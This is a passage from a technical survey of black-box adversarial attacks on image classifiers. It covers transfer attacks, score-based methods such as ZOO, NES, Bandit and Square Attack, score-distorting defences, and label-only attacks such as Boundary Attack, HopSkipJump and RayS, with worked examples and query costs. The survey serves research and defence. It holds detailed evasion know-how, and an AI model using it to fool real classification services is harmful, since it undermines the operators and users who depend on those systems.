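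Wang and colleagues' comparison fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation. At every step, OPS gathers gradients from many altered copies of the picture, while plain momentum needs only one gradient. They acknowledge the problem and ask for future work to report the computation used, but their tables don't show how much of the gain from 57.9% to 98.8% an attacker could get by using the same amount of computation on a simpler method.

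The conditions also favour the attacker. A budget of 16/255 is four times the one Fazlija and colleagues' robust network was trained for. All eight standard networks also sort pictures into the same thousand ImageNet classes, whereas a private service may have its own classes and training data.

The success rates can also overstate how well the attacks work, because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a success, including any that the model would have got wrong anyway. Against the adversarially trained network, even the weakest attack scored about 39%, and most scored no more than 51%. Many of these errors are probably mistakes the network would have made without an attack. The targeted results support this, because almost no attack could make that network give a chosen label on more than 0.3% of the pictures.

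Defences can also change the ranking of attacks. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* describes a method that optimises the perturbation for shifted copies of the picture. With four surrogates, the paper reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defences of its time. In the 2026 benchmark, with one surrogate, this method and momentum alone both had a success rate of 57.9% against VGG-16. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the picture with an image generator, the method succeeded on 32.3%, compared with 13.3% for momentum.

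### Why targeted examples transfer less

Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones made by existing methods almost never kept their target label. A targeted attack has to raise one class above all the others, so the surrogate and the target model must agree about many more differences between classes than an untargeted attack requires. If a perturbation makes "ostrich" the top class on the surrogate but "crane" scores slightly higher on the target model, it has failed as a targeted attack on "ostrich", though it would count as a successful untargeted one.

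Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten, and most still did much worse. These four use different transformations:

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T (learns which to combine) | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DeCoWA (warps the picture) | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
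| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

ViT is one of the four transformers. L2T was the best targeted attack in its group by a wide margin, although it was designed for untargeted use. In their text, Wang and colleagues instead rank Everywhere first. That attack was designed for targeted use and repeats the target object's features across many regions of the picture. But in their own table, Everywhere averages 41.3% over all models and L2T averages 56.6%.

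Liu and colleagues achieved targeted transfer by using several surrogates, and reported that a large proportion of their examples kept the target label. In the benchmark, success depended heavily on the model being attacked. With four convolutional surrogates, their basic method produced the chosen label on less than 1% of pictures for every transformer. A newer method that samples many variants of the surrogate reached 15% to 69%.

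### Is a surrogate attack model-agnostic?

Papernot and colleagues' method needs only labels from the target and works on trees as well as networks, so it meets the definition of a model-agnostic attack. Pure transfer needs even less from the target. Yet each perturbation comes from a gradient. In their glossary, Wang and colleagues list gradient use as a key criterion for distinguishing white-box from black-box attacks, but they still classify transfer attacks as black-box, which is the better choice.

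The term "model-agnostic" accurately describes what the attack requires from the target, but it can mislead readers about the results. The same examples may cause one network to misclassify nearly every picture and another to misclassify only a few, and an attacker who only transfers examples gets no feedback with which to improve them. Attacks that search using the target's outputs do get this feedback, and some of them use a surrogate's gradient to choose their queries. "Model-agnostic" also doesn't mean "gradient-free", since a surrogate attack uses the surrogate's gradients instead of the target's.

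A defense that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker can still fail against steps computed from a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on adversarial examples made with signed gradient steps of 0.15, then attacked it with steps of 0.3. The attack succeeded 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time using a surrogate's. After training with steps of 0.3 instead, the surrogate attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

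## Attacks that use only the model's scores

An attacker who can query the target and see its class probabilities doesn't need a surrogate, because the probabilities show which changes to the image move it toward misclassification. Some attacks use this feedback to estimate the target's gradient, and others search for an adversarial example without estimating one.

### Finite differences

To estimate how fast a score changes with one pixel, brighten the pixel by a small amount h, then darken it by the same amount, and divide the difference between the two scores by 2h. For the grey four-pixel picture and h = 0.01, this takes eight queries:

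| Pixel | Probability of A, pixel brighter | Probability of A, pixel darker | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6985 | 0.6814 | +0.86 |
| 2 | 0.6857 | 0.6942 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 0.6921 | 0.6878 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 0.6878 | 0.6921 | −0.21 |

The signs are (+, −, +, −), and the attacker moves each pixel in the direction opposite its sign to lower the probability of A. With ε = 0.15, this step lowers z to −0.4 and changes the answer to B, as it does for an attacker who can read the weights. The attacker confirms the result with a ninth query.

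The method needs precise scores. If the classifier rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, nudging the first pixel would still give 0.70 and 0.68, but nudging any of the other three would give 0.69 both times. Nudges of 0.05 instead of 0.01 would reveal all four signs again.

Cost is a bigger problem. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient estimate takes 301,056 queries, and an iterative attack needs a new estimate at every step. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that one commercial image classifier cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, a single gradient estimate would cost about $720.

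### ZOO

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), short for zeroth order optimisation, made finite differences practical by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 pixel values at random, measures the slope for each with two queries, changes those values and then picks another 128. It uses a version of the Adam optimiser that keeps separate records for each value.

The objective is close to Carlini and Wagner's, but they used logits, which a black-box attacker can't see. Chen and colleagues replace each logit with the logarithm of the class's probability. With exact scores, this loses nothing, because softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. For the grey picture, ln 0.69 − ln 0.31 = 0.8, which is z.

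On digits and CIFAR-10, ZOO nearly matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. When any wrong label counted as success, it fooled the networks on every picture, with average L2 distances of 1.50 on digits and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.48 and 0.18 for the white-box attack. When the attacker chose the label, ZOO succeeded 98.9% and 96.8% of the time, while signed gradient steps computed on a surrogate model succeeded only 7.5% and 11.5% of the time.

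Chen and colleagues compare success rates and running times but not the number of queries, and the surrogate attack needs far fewer. They trained the surrogate from 150 seed pictures in five rounds, which takes about 4,800 queries if the set doubles every round, and then used it to attack every picture. ZOO ran for up to 3,000 iterations on each digit, or 768,000 queries, and repeated this for up to nine values of the constant c.

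For large photographs, ZOO also shrinks the search space by optimising a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it smoothly to fit the picture. On Inception v3, this reduces the number of values to optimise from 268,203 to 3,072. The attack fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 photographs within 1,500 iterations. Chen and colleagues note that this many iterations means measuring 192,000 slopes, fewer than the picture has values, but each slope takes two queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries per picture. The average L2 distance was 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack.

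An attack restricted to a small perturbation grid may have no adversarial example to find. A 32 by 32 grid was not enough for one photograph of a bagel, so the attack enlarged the grid to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 during the search. It also sampled more often from regions where earlier changes had been large. The network first classified the image as a grand piano at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. The attack failed without the gradual enlargement, and it needed about 2,200 more iterations without the preferential sampling.

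In ZOO, Chen and colleagues nudge pixel values by h = 0.0001, while one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit picture is about 0.004. The attack as tested therefore needs a service that accepts finer pixel values, because saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round the nudges away.

### Averaging over random directions

A query can also change every pixel at once. Ilyas and colleagues do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its derivatives. The attacker draws random directions u₁, …, uₙ from a normal distribution, queries the picture shifted both ways along each, and computes

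ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where F is the score and σ sets the size of the shift. Each difference, divided by 2σ, is approximately the slope along one direction, g·uᵢ, where g is the true gradient. Multiplying by uᵢ turns this slope back into a list of pixel values. Any one product is a poor estimate, but the average of (g·u)u over all directions is g, because the entries of u are independent and have variance 1.

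Directions made of 1s and −1s have the same property and are easier to work with by hand. For the slopes of z in the four-pixel classifier, four of them give

| Direction u | Slope along u | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 8 | (8, −8, 8, −8) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | (2, 2, −2, −2) |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 4 | (4, −4, −4, 4) |
| Average | | (4, −2, 1, −1) |

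The average is exactly w because these four directions are at right angles to each other. The first two directions alone give an average of (5, −3, 5, −3), which has all the right signs and takes four queries instead of eight. The first and third give (2, 2, 0, 0), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel and zeros for the last two. Random directions save queries only if the attack can tolerate errors like these.

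The attack can work even when its gradient estimates are very inaccurate. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 50 queries per step, two for each of 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so each step is almost at right angles to the gradient. But the errors in different steps are independent and tend to cancel, while the small correct part of each step accumulates. A small gain on each of the 268,203 values then adds up to a large change in the score.

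The attack used the estimated gradients in projected gradient descent, with signed steps and an L∞ budget of 0.05. It made the model assign a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of 1,000 pictures. The median number of queries was 11,550, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences.

A service that returns scores for only the top few classes is harder to push towards a chosen class, because that class may not be among them. Ilyas and colleagues start from a picture of the chosen class and move it towards the original by repeatedly shrinking the allowed distance between the two. Between reductions, they take NES steps that raise the chosen class's score to keep it on the list. With only the top label and its score visible, this succeeded on 93.6% of pictures at a median of 49,624 queries. The same method made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph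 of skiers "dog", with an allowed distance of 0.1. That result covers a single picture, but the attack worked even though the service's full list of labels was unknown and its scores weren't probabilities.

### Using what gradients have in common

NES treats every direction as equally likely, but the gradients of image classifiers follow patterns. They tend to have similar values at neighbouring pixels, and they change little from one small step of the attack to the next. In 2019, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry introduced an attack called Bandit that uses both patterns as priors, which are assumptions that guide the gradient estimate before any query.

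The first prior reduces the number of unknowns. If each pixel of the grey picture becomes a block of four identical pixels with identical weights, finite differences take 32 queries. An attacker who assumes that pixels within a block behave alike can change all four together and needs only eight queries. ZOO's small grid relies on the same assumption.

The second prior lets the attacker reuse the results of old queries. Bandit keeps a running estimate of the gradient and tests two versions of it, one with a small random change added and one with the same change subtracted. It then shifts the estimate towards the version that raises the loss more, so the attacker only has to correct the previous estimate with each pair of queries.

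Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran the NES and Bandit attacks on the same ImageNet classifier. The success rates were almost equal, at 99.3% for NES and 99.6% for Bandit, but NES used an average of 1,406 queries and Bandit used 428.

### Searching without a gradient

SimBA, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2019, is among the simplest attacks that use scores. The attacker picks a pixel value at random and raises it by a fixed step. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries lowering the value instead. The attacker then moves on to a value not yet tried. Instead of changing single pixels, the attacker can also add or subtract smooth wave patterns that cover the whole picture.

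On the grey picture with a step of 0.15, SimBA might begin with the first pixel. Brightening it raises the probability of A, so the attacker darkens it instead, and z falls to 0.2. Brightening the second pixel then lowers z to −0.1, which changes the answer to B after three queries. If the attacker always tries brightening first, the worst pixel order takes six queries. The attack needs few queries here because each one tests a change large enough to keep, whereas a change of 0.01 only shows how the score responds.

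SignHunter, from 2020, looks for the best combination of signs under an L∞ budget. It starts with the same sign for every pixel, then tries reversing the whole picture, each half, each quarter and so on, keeping the reversals that help. With ε = 0.15, brightening all four pixels gives z = 1.1 and darkening them all gives 0.5. Reversing either half doesn't lower z further, nor does reversing the first pixel. Reversing the second pixel gives (−, +, −, −) and z = −0.1, after six queries in all.

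Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, also keeps every change at the edge of the L∞ budget. At each step, the attacker picks a square at a random position and sets all its pixels to ε above or below their original values, with one random sign for each colour. The attacker keeps the square if the loss improves and otherwise discards it and tries another. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on. Dashtbani and colleagues began with squares covering 5% of the pixels, about 50 by 50 on a 224 by 224 picture.

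Both restrictions make sense. For a linear score, the strongest perturbation changes every pixel by the full ε, so trying smaller changes wastes queries. A square changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel out in a convolutional filter the way separate random changes to each pixel would.

These searches don't need a smooth score, so they can succeed where estimated gradients are zero, as with the one-question tree. But the score stays the same until a change to the input crosses a threshold, so against a large tree with flat scores the search could amount to guessing.

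### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai changed only one pixel, the smallest possible change under L0. A pixel's position is a whole number and the network's response to an extreme colour may be far from linear, so the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to which pixel to change and what colour to make it. They used differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidates at once.

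According to the textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples*, each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search may start with 400 candidates. To make a new one, the attacker picks three existing candidates at random and combines each of their five numbers by the rule

new = first + 0.5 · (second − third)

If the three red values are 200, 120 and 40, the new red value is 240. If the three horizontal positions are 10, 20 and 14, the new pixel is in column 13. The new candidate replaces the old one only if it does better, for example by giving the correct class a lower probability. As the candidates become more alike, their differences shrink and the search takes smaller steps. It stops when a candidate changes the label or when the search reaches the maximum number of generations.

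Evolution is hardly necessary for the grey four-pixel picture. Setting the first pixel below 0.3 or the second above 0.9 changes the answer, and no change to either of the others does. A candidate with a randomly chosen pixel and brightness therefore works one time in ten, and a first generation of 400 would contain about 40 solutions. Solutions for photographs are much rarer, and each further generation of that size takes 400 more queries.

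Attacks that may change several pixels can use feedback on each one. BruSLe, a 2024 attack with an L0 budget (a limit on the number of pixels changed), replaces selected pixels with those of a fixed artificial image and keeps a statistical record of which replacements helped. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) found that BruSLe fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 79.8% of pictures within 1,000 queries, and that its successful attacks took 235 queries on average. An evolutionary search with a population of 400 would complete only two and a half generations in 1,000 queries.

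### Success rates and query counts

The figures below are for undefended networks trained on ImageNet, except the last two rows, which are for CIFAR-10. "Limit" is the most queries the attacker could use on one picture.

| Attack | Goal | Network | Norm and budget | Limit | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Any error | Inception v3 | L2, minimised | 384,000 | 88.9% | not given |
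| NES | Chosen label | Inception v3 | L∞, 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | Any error | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 1,406 (mean) |
| ZO-signSGD | Any error | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 79.2% | 1,615 (mean) |
| Bandit | Any error | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 428 (mean) |
| SignHunter | Any error | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% | 314 (mean) |
| Square Attack | Any error | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% | 74 (mean) |
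| Square Attack | Any error | ResNet-18 | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% | 115 (mean) |
| Square Attack | Any error | ResNet-18 | L2, 1.0 | 10,000 | 97.8% | 830 (mean) |

Only the five ResNet-50 rows are directly comparable, because Dashtbani and colleagues ran those attacks on the same pictures with code from one collection. Of these attacks, the two that search without estimating a gradient needed the fewest queries. The mean query counts leave out failed attacks. This makes ZO-signSGD, another gradient estimator that uses only signs, look better than it should, because it failed on a fifth of the pictures.

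The two NES rows differ in both goal and network, so they don't show that ResNet-50 is easier to fool. The ZOO row has a different objective, which is to make the perturbation small. For Square Attack, changing the norm and its budget on the same network raised the mean from 115 to 830.

Papers can report different query counts for the same attack even when they use the same model and perturbation budget. Javeri and colleagues also ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, but their mean over successful attacks was 134 queries instead of 74. Their cap of 1,000 queries was lower, which could only have reduced the mean. Small differences between attacks tested in different papers are therefore weak evidence that one attack is more efficient, but the gap between 74 and 1,406 queries is too large to dismiss.

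Square Attack has also found a use in white-box evaluations, as part of AutoAttack.

### Defences that alter the scores

All these attacks depend on truthful scores, so a defender can leave the network alone and change what it returns. Javeri and colleagues compared several defences of this kind, along with one that adds random noise to the input, on a CIFAR-10 network. The success rates are for an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries:

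| Defence | Bandit | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Noise added to the input | 41.5% | 66.5% | 80.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 25.1% | 21.1% | 47.3% |
| AAA | 38.1% | 32.1% | 43.4% |
| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 14.5% | 30.7% |

Input noise lowers accuracy (by 1% in this test) because it sometimes pushes a picture across a decision boundary. The other three defences distort the scores but rarely or never change the predicted label.

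Random logit scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by a new random positive factor for each query. With factors between 0.5 and 10, the four-pixel classifier could report a probability for class A from 0.60 to 0.9997 for the same grey picture. If the factor for the first query is 0.6, the attacker infers a z of 0.48. If a much better candidate with a true z of 0.2 then gets a factor of 5, it appears to have a z of 1.0 and the attacker rejects it. One misleadingly low score can make the attacker keep rejecting better candidates for a long time.

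A positive factor can't change the sign of z, however, so the attacker still sees the label change when the attack succeeds. This probably explains why, with factors of up to 1,000, Square Attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 48.5% of pictures, and why those successes took only 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. For nearly half the pictures, one of the first few random patterns apparently fools the model before the search relies much on scores, while the defence stops the attacks that need scores to guide them.

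An attacker can try to overcome a random defence by sending each picture several times and averaging the answers. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% when the defence's factors went up to 10, and from 36.3% to 42.5% when they went up to 1,000. Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that their defence withstands this attack better than earlier random defences, one of which failed to stop 82.7% of attacks.

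With three or more classes, an attacker can do better than averaging by comparing ratios of the gaps between logits, which cancels the random factor. If the logits are (2, 1, 0), the gap between the top two is half the gap between first and last, whatever factor multiplies them all. If a change to the picture makes them (1.8, 1.2, 0), the ratio falls to a third, and the attacker can see this with one query. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could do this calculation. The defence might work better if the service returned rounded probabilities, because large factors would make most of them round to 0 or 1.

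AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers"), a defense from 2022, alters the reported scores without randomness so that, over parts of the range, the attacker's loss appears to get worse when it is really getting better. Dashtbani and colleagues' Pendulum attack gets past the version with a wave-shaped loss. After several failed attempts to move in one direction, it reverses and accepts changes that seem to make the loss worse, then reverses again when it gets stuck. This raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the mean number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

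### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues try to control the direction an attacker infers from the scores. For every query, their defence uses the model's gradients to calculate which false probabilities would make the attacker's loss appear to slope the wrong way. It limits the total change to the probabilities and keeps the top label the same. The defence makes answers about 15% slower.

In their theory, an attacker misjudges whether a small step in a random direction helps or hurts with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the false scores. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures under Square Attack, the average angle was about 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. The attacker would therefore misjudge roughly 15% of small steps, instead of 5%.

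That alone doesn't seem enough to cut the success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, since a search that is right 85% of the time should still make progress. Square Attack's successful runs against this defence took only 11 queries on average, so here too the search seems to either succeed almost immediately or get stuck. The false scores may create dead ends that the angle doesn't reflect.

Other defenses sometimes did better than gradient confusion, so the claim that it lowers success rates consistently across all the tests is too strong. Random logit scaling did slightly better against Bandit on CIFAR-10. On a vision transformer, Square Attack had a success rate of 26.7% against AAA and 33.8% against gradient confusion, and SignHunter had 15.1% and 21.4%.

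The tests with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to a known defence, are also weaker evidence than they seem, because none of the attacks in this comparison was designed for gradient confusion. Javeri and colleagues tried averaging and Pendulum against each defence on the transformer and took the higher success rate, which was 30.1% for gradient confusion, 36.2% for random logit scaling and 40.5% for AAA. But gradient confusion gives the same answer to the same query, so averaging only wastes queries, and Pendulum exploits the shape of AAA's loss. Both did worse against gradient confusion than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded 33.8% of the time. Even with that higher figure, gradient confusion has the lowest worst-case success rate of the three defences.

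These defences also make the scores less useful to honest users. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes that gradient confusion made to each picture's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average. This is more than its nominal limit of 0.5 and means that about 29 percentage points moved from some classes to others. The average for random logit scaling was 0.33. Under either defence, the scores would be of little use to a doctor or a fraud investigator who relies on the difference between 60% and 95%.

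The label is harder to falsify than the scores, because a defence that preserves accuracy has to return the correct label. An attacker can ignore the scores and use only the label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't work against label-only attacks, but note that these need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens. So distorting the scores can at most force an attacker to make as many queries as they would if the service returned no scores. A service whose customers don't need scores can get the same protection by leaving them out.

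## Attacks that use only the predicted label

A service that returns only a label doesn't provide the scores that score-based attacks rely on. For the grey four-pixel picture, the label stays A as long as every pixel changes by less than 0.1, so small changes don't show which direction to move in. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that putting the label into a loss such as Carlini and Wagner's doesn't help, because the resulting loss is a step function.

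The distance to the boundary does change gradually. For a direction v of length 1, let

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + r·v

An attacker can measure g(v) using only predicted labels, and a small change in v usually changes g(v) only slightly. Minimising g over all directions is equivalent to Szegedy and colleagues' smallest-change problem, with the perturbation split into a direction and a length.

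Even an attacker with a fixed budget needs to measure the distance to the boundary. With ε = 0.15, 13 of the 16 ways to change all four pixels by ε leave the answer at A, so the attacker can't rank those 13 by label and has to compare their distances instead. Darkening every pixel equally reaches the boundary at a change of 0.4 per pixel, while darkening the outer two and brightening the middle two reaches it at 0.2. The attacker can therefore start from the second pattern and keep improving it until the distance falls below the budget.

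### Measuring a distance with labels

The attack needs one misclassified picture to start from, however different it is from the original. For the grey picture, (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) works, since its score is −0.7 and its predicted label is B. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two pictures. It is still A halfway along, at (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5), so the change lies in the further half. It is B three quarters of the way along, so the change lies in the third quarter. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the change to within 1/1,024 of the line's length.

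The crossing is at (0.233, 0.5, 0.767, 0.5), an L2 distance of 0.377 from the grey picture. The minimum distance is 0.171. More bisection can't close this gap, because this direction brightens the third pixel, which makes class A more likely. The rest of the attack searches for a better direction.

Bisection finds a point where the label changes, but not always the nearest one. In the curved four-pixel classifier, a signed step of 0.4 overshoots, so an attacker who checked only that distance would wrongly conclude that the direction never changes the label. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure the first distance by moving outwards in small steps until the label changes, then bisecting. For later directions, which differ only slightly from the current one, they search near the previous distance.

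### Boundary Attack

Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, was the first effective label-only attack on large networks. It starts from random noise that the model misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary by trial and error, without measuring g. In each attempt, the attacker takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original the same, and then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new picture.

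Suppose the attack on the grey picture has reached (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5), at a distance of 0.424. Moving 20% closer to the grey picture in a straight line would change the answer back to A. But if the attack first takes a sideways step that brightens the second pixel by about 0.1, the same 20% move keeps the answer at B and reduces the distance to 0.339.

The attack adjusts the two step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale and the attacker takes smaller steps. The step towards the original also shrinks when too many attempts fail, and the attack ends when that step is almost zero.

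Brendel and colleagues compared the results with gradient attacks on ResNet-50. The sizes below are square roots of their median squared change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Typical change | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.00027 | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.00047 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.00032 | 1,200,000 | 0 |

Boundary Attack seems to match methods that have full access to the model, but it uses 1.2 million queries per picture. Cheng and colleagues object that the comparison used Carlini and Wagner's attack with a single value of the constant c. When they searched for the best c for each picture, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached an average L2 distance of 1.94 on ResNet-50, while Boundary Attack was at 3.77 after about 261,000 queries.

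Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name each model ranked first. They show five examples for each model. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most had a typical change of 0.03 to 0.1 per pixel value, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

### OPT and Sign-OPT

Each query in a random walk provides little information. Cheng and colleagues' OPT attack treats the distance g as an ordinary function of direction and tries to minimise it. It makes a small random change to the direction, measures how much g changes, and uses the result to estimate the slope of g, as score-based attacks do for a score. Each step averages 20 such estimates.

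On ResNet-50, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for Boundary Attack after 123,000. Cheng and colleagues conclude that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries than Boundary Attack for similar or smaller perturbations. Their results on digits come close to this, since OPT's perturbations were smaller after 52,000 queries than Boundary Attack's after 143,000, but the saving on photographs is smaller.

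They also prove that OPT needs at most on the order of d/δ² steps to bring the average squared slope of g down to δ², where d is the number of pixel values. The proof assumes that the slope of g never changes abruptly. The slope can also be small at a local minimum, so this doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

OPT doesn't require the model to have gradients. For the one-question tree, whose threshold is 0.4, the boundary is at a distance of 0.141 in the direction (−1, 0, 1, 0) and 0.1 in the direction (−1, 0, 0, 0). The distance falls smoothly as the direction turns from the first to the second. Against a large set of boosted decision trees trained on digits, OPT found perturbations with an average length of 0.55 in about 32,000 queries, roughly half as many as it needed for a convolutional network.

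Measuring the distance to the boundary by bisection takes many queries for each nudged direction. *Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids most of these queries by checking only whether a nudge brings the boundary closer, which takes one query. The attacker queries the model at the old distance in the nudged direction. If the model gets the picture wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction, and if not, it is further away.

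In the four-pixel example, the starting direction is (−0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and the distance is 0.377. The attacker adds 0.1 to each entry in turn, queries at the old distance, and gets the labels A, B, A, B. The attacker should therefore lower the first and third entries and raise the second and fourth. Changing each by 0.5 gives the direction (−1.21, 0.5, 0.21, 0.5), and another bisection puts the boundary at 0.185. This step took four queries and one bisection, and it removed more than 90% of the excess over the minimum distance. On photographs, Sign-OPT has to use random nudges, typically 200 per step.

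### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use labels to find out which way the boundary faces. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers whose answers are partly random, sets out its three repeated steps:

1. Bisect the line between the original and the current adversarial example to find a point on the boundary.
2. Query many random points close to it, and use the labels to estimate the direction at right angles to the boundary.
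3. Step in that direction, away from the boundary, and start again.

The second step adds up the random directions that lead to the correct label and subtracts those that lead to a wrong one. The components parallel to the boundary cancel on average, because a direction and its mirror image get the same label when the boundary is flat. The remaining vector is perpendicular to the boundary and points from the wrong side to the correct one.

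This estimate is coarser than one made from scores. At the boundary point (0.233, 0.5, 0.767, 0.5), small steps along (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) all give A. The average of these directions is (1, 0, 0, 0), whereas the scores for the same four directions gave exactly (4, −2, 1, −1). Even so, a step of the recommended size in the opposite direction turns the first pixel black, and bisecting from there reduces the distance from 0.377 to 0.262. More random directions would reveal the other three weights.

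*PopSkipJump* gives the size of the probes as the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. For a picture with 150,528 values at an L2 distance of 10, the size of the whole probe is less than 0.0001. Like ZOO, the attack therefore needs either a service that accepts finer pixel values than an ordinary image file holds or probes larger than specified.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeds more often than Boundary Attack and OPT, and with smaller median perturbations.

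### RayS

Under L∞, an attacker can change every pixel by the same amount and search only for the signs. RayS, which Chen and Gu introduced in 2020, reverses blocks of signs in the same order as SignHunter, but it compares distances instead of scores and keeps a reversal only if the boundary gets closer. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, set out the procedure, which runs like this on the grey picture:

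| Signs reversed | New direction | L∞ distance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (+, +, +, +) | no error | |
| All | (−, −, −, −) | 0.4 | yes |
| First half | (+, +, −, −) | no error | no |
| Second half | (−, −, +, +) | 0.4 | no |
| Pixel 1 | (+, −, −, −) | no error | no |
| Pixel 2 | (−, +, −, −) | 0.133 | yes |
| Pixel 3 | (−, +, +, −) | 0.2 | no |
| Pixel 4 | (−, +, −, +) | 0.1 | yes |

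The result is the fast gradient sign method's step, at the smallest ε that works. One query at the current best distance is enough to reject a reversal that doesn't help.

For untargeted attacks under L∞, searching over signs is far more efficient than estimating gradients. Yuan and colleagues gave each attack 5,000 queries against an ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.03. RayS, which searches over signs, succeeded on 93.4% of the images, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which estimate gradients, succeeded on 19.2% and 7.8%. Part of this gap arises because Sign-OPT tries to minimise L2 distance, and it often does better than HopSkipJump in L2 comparisons.

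*ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries that RayS uses to measure distances. It compares two reversals at a time without finding the exact distance of either. It first tests both at the current best distance. If neither fools the model, the attack moves on after two queries. If only one does, the attack keeps that one. If both do, it lowers the distance until only one still fools the model. One version bases the test distances on the median of the distances observed in the paper's experiments, so that each test has a good chance of telling the two directions apart.

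### A better starting direction

RayS and *ADBA* both begin by brightening every pixel, which is a poor direction for most photographs. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) propose a starting direction that requires no queries. Their attack, DPAttack, divides the picture into small blocks and measures how much each spatial frequency varies from block to block. It then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel.

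This start is much closer to the boundary. On ResNet-50, its median L∞ distance was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for ordinary random noise and 0.533 for RayS's start. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because networks are most sensitive to the frequencies in which the picture varies most, but the evidence for this is weaker. For ResNet-50, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was above 0.9 for the two colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel that they say matters most. They also tried a pattern of alternating blocks of plus and minus signs that ignores the picture's frequencies, and its median distance was almost as good, at 0.072. Much of the benefit probably comes from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign, as Square Attack does.

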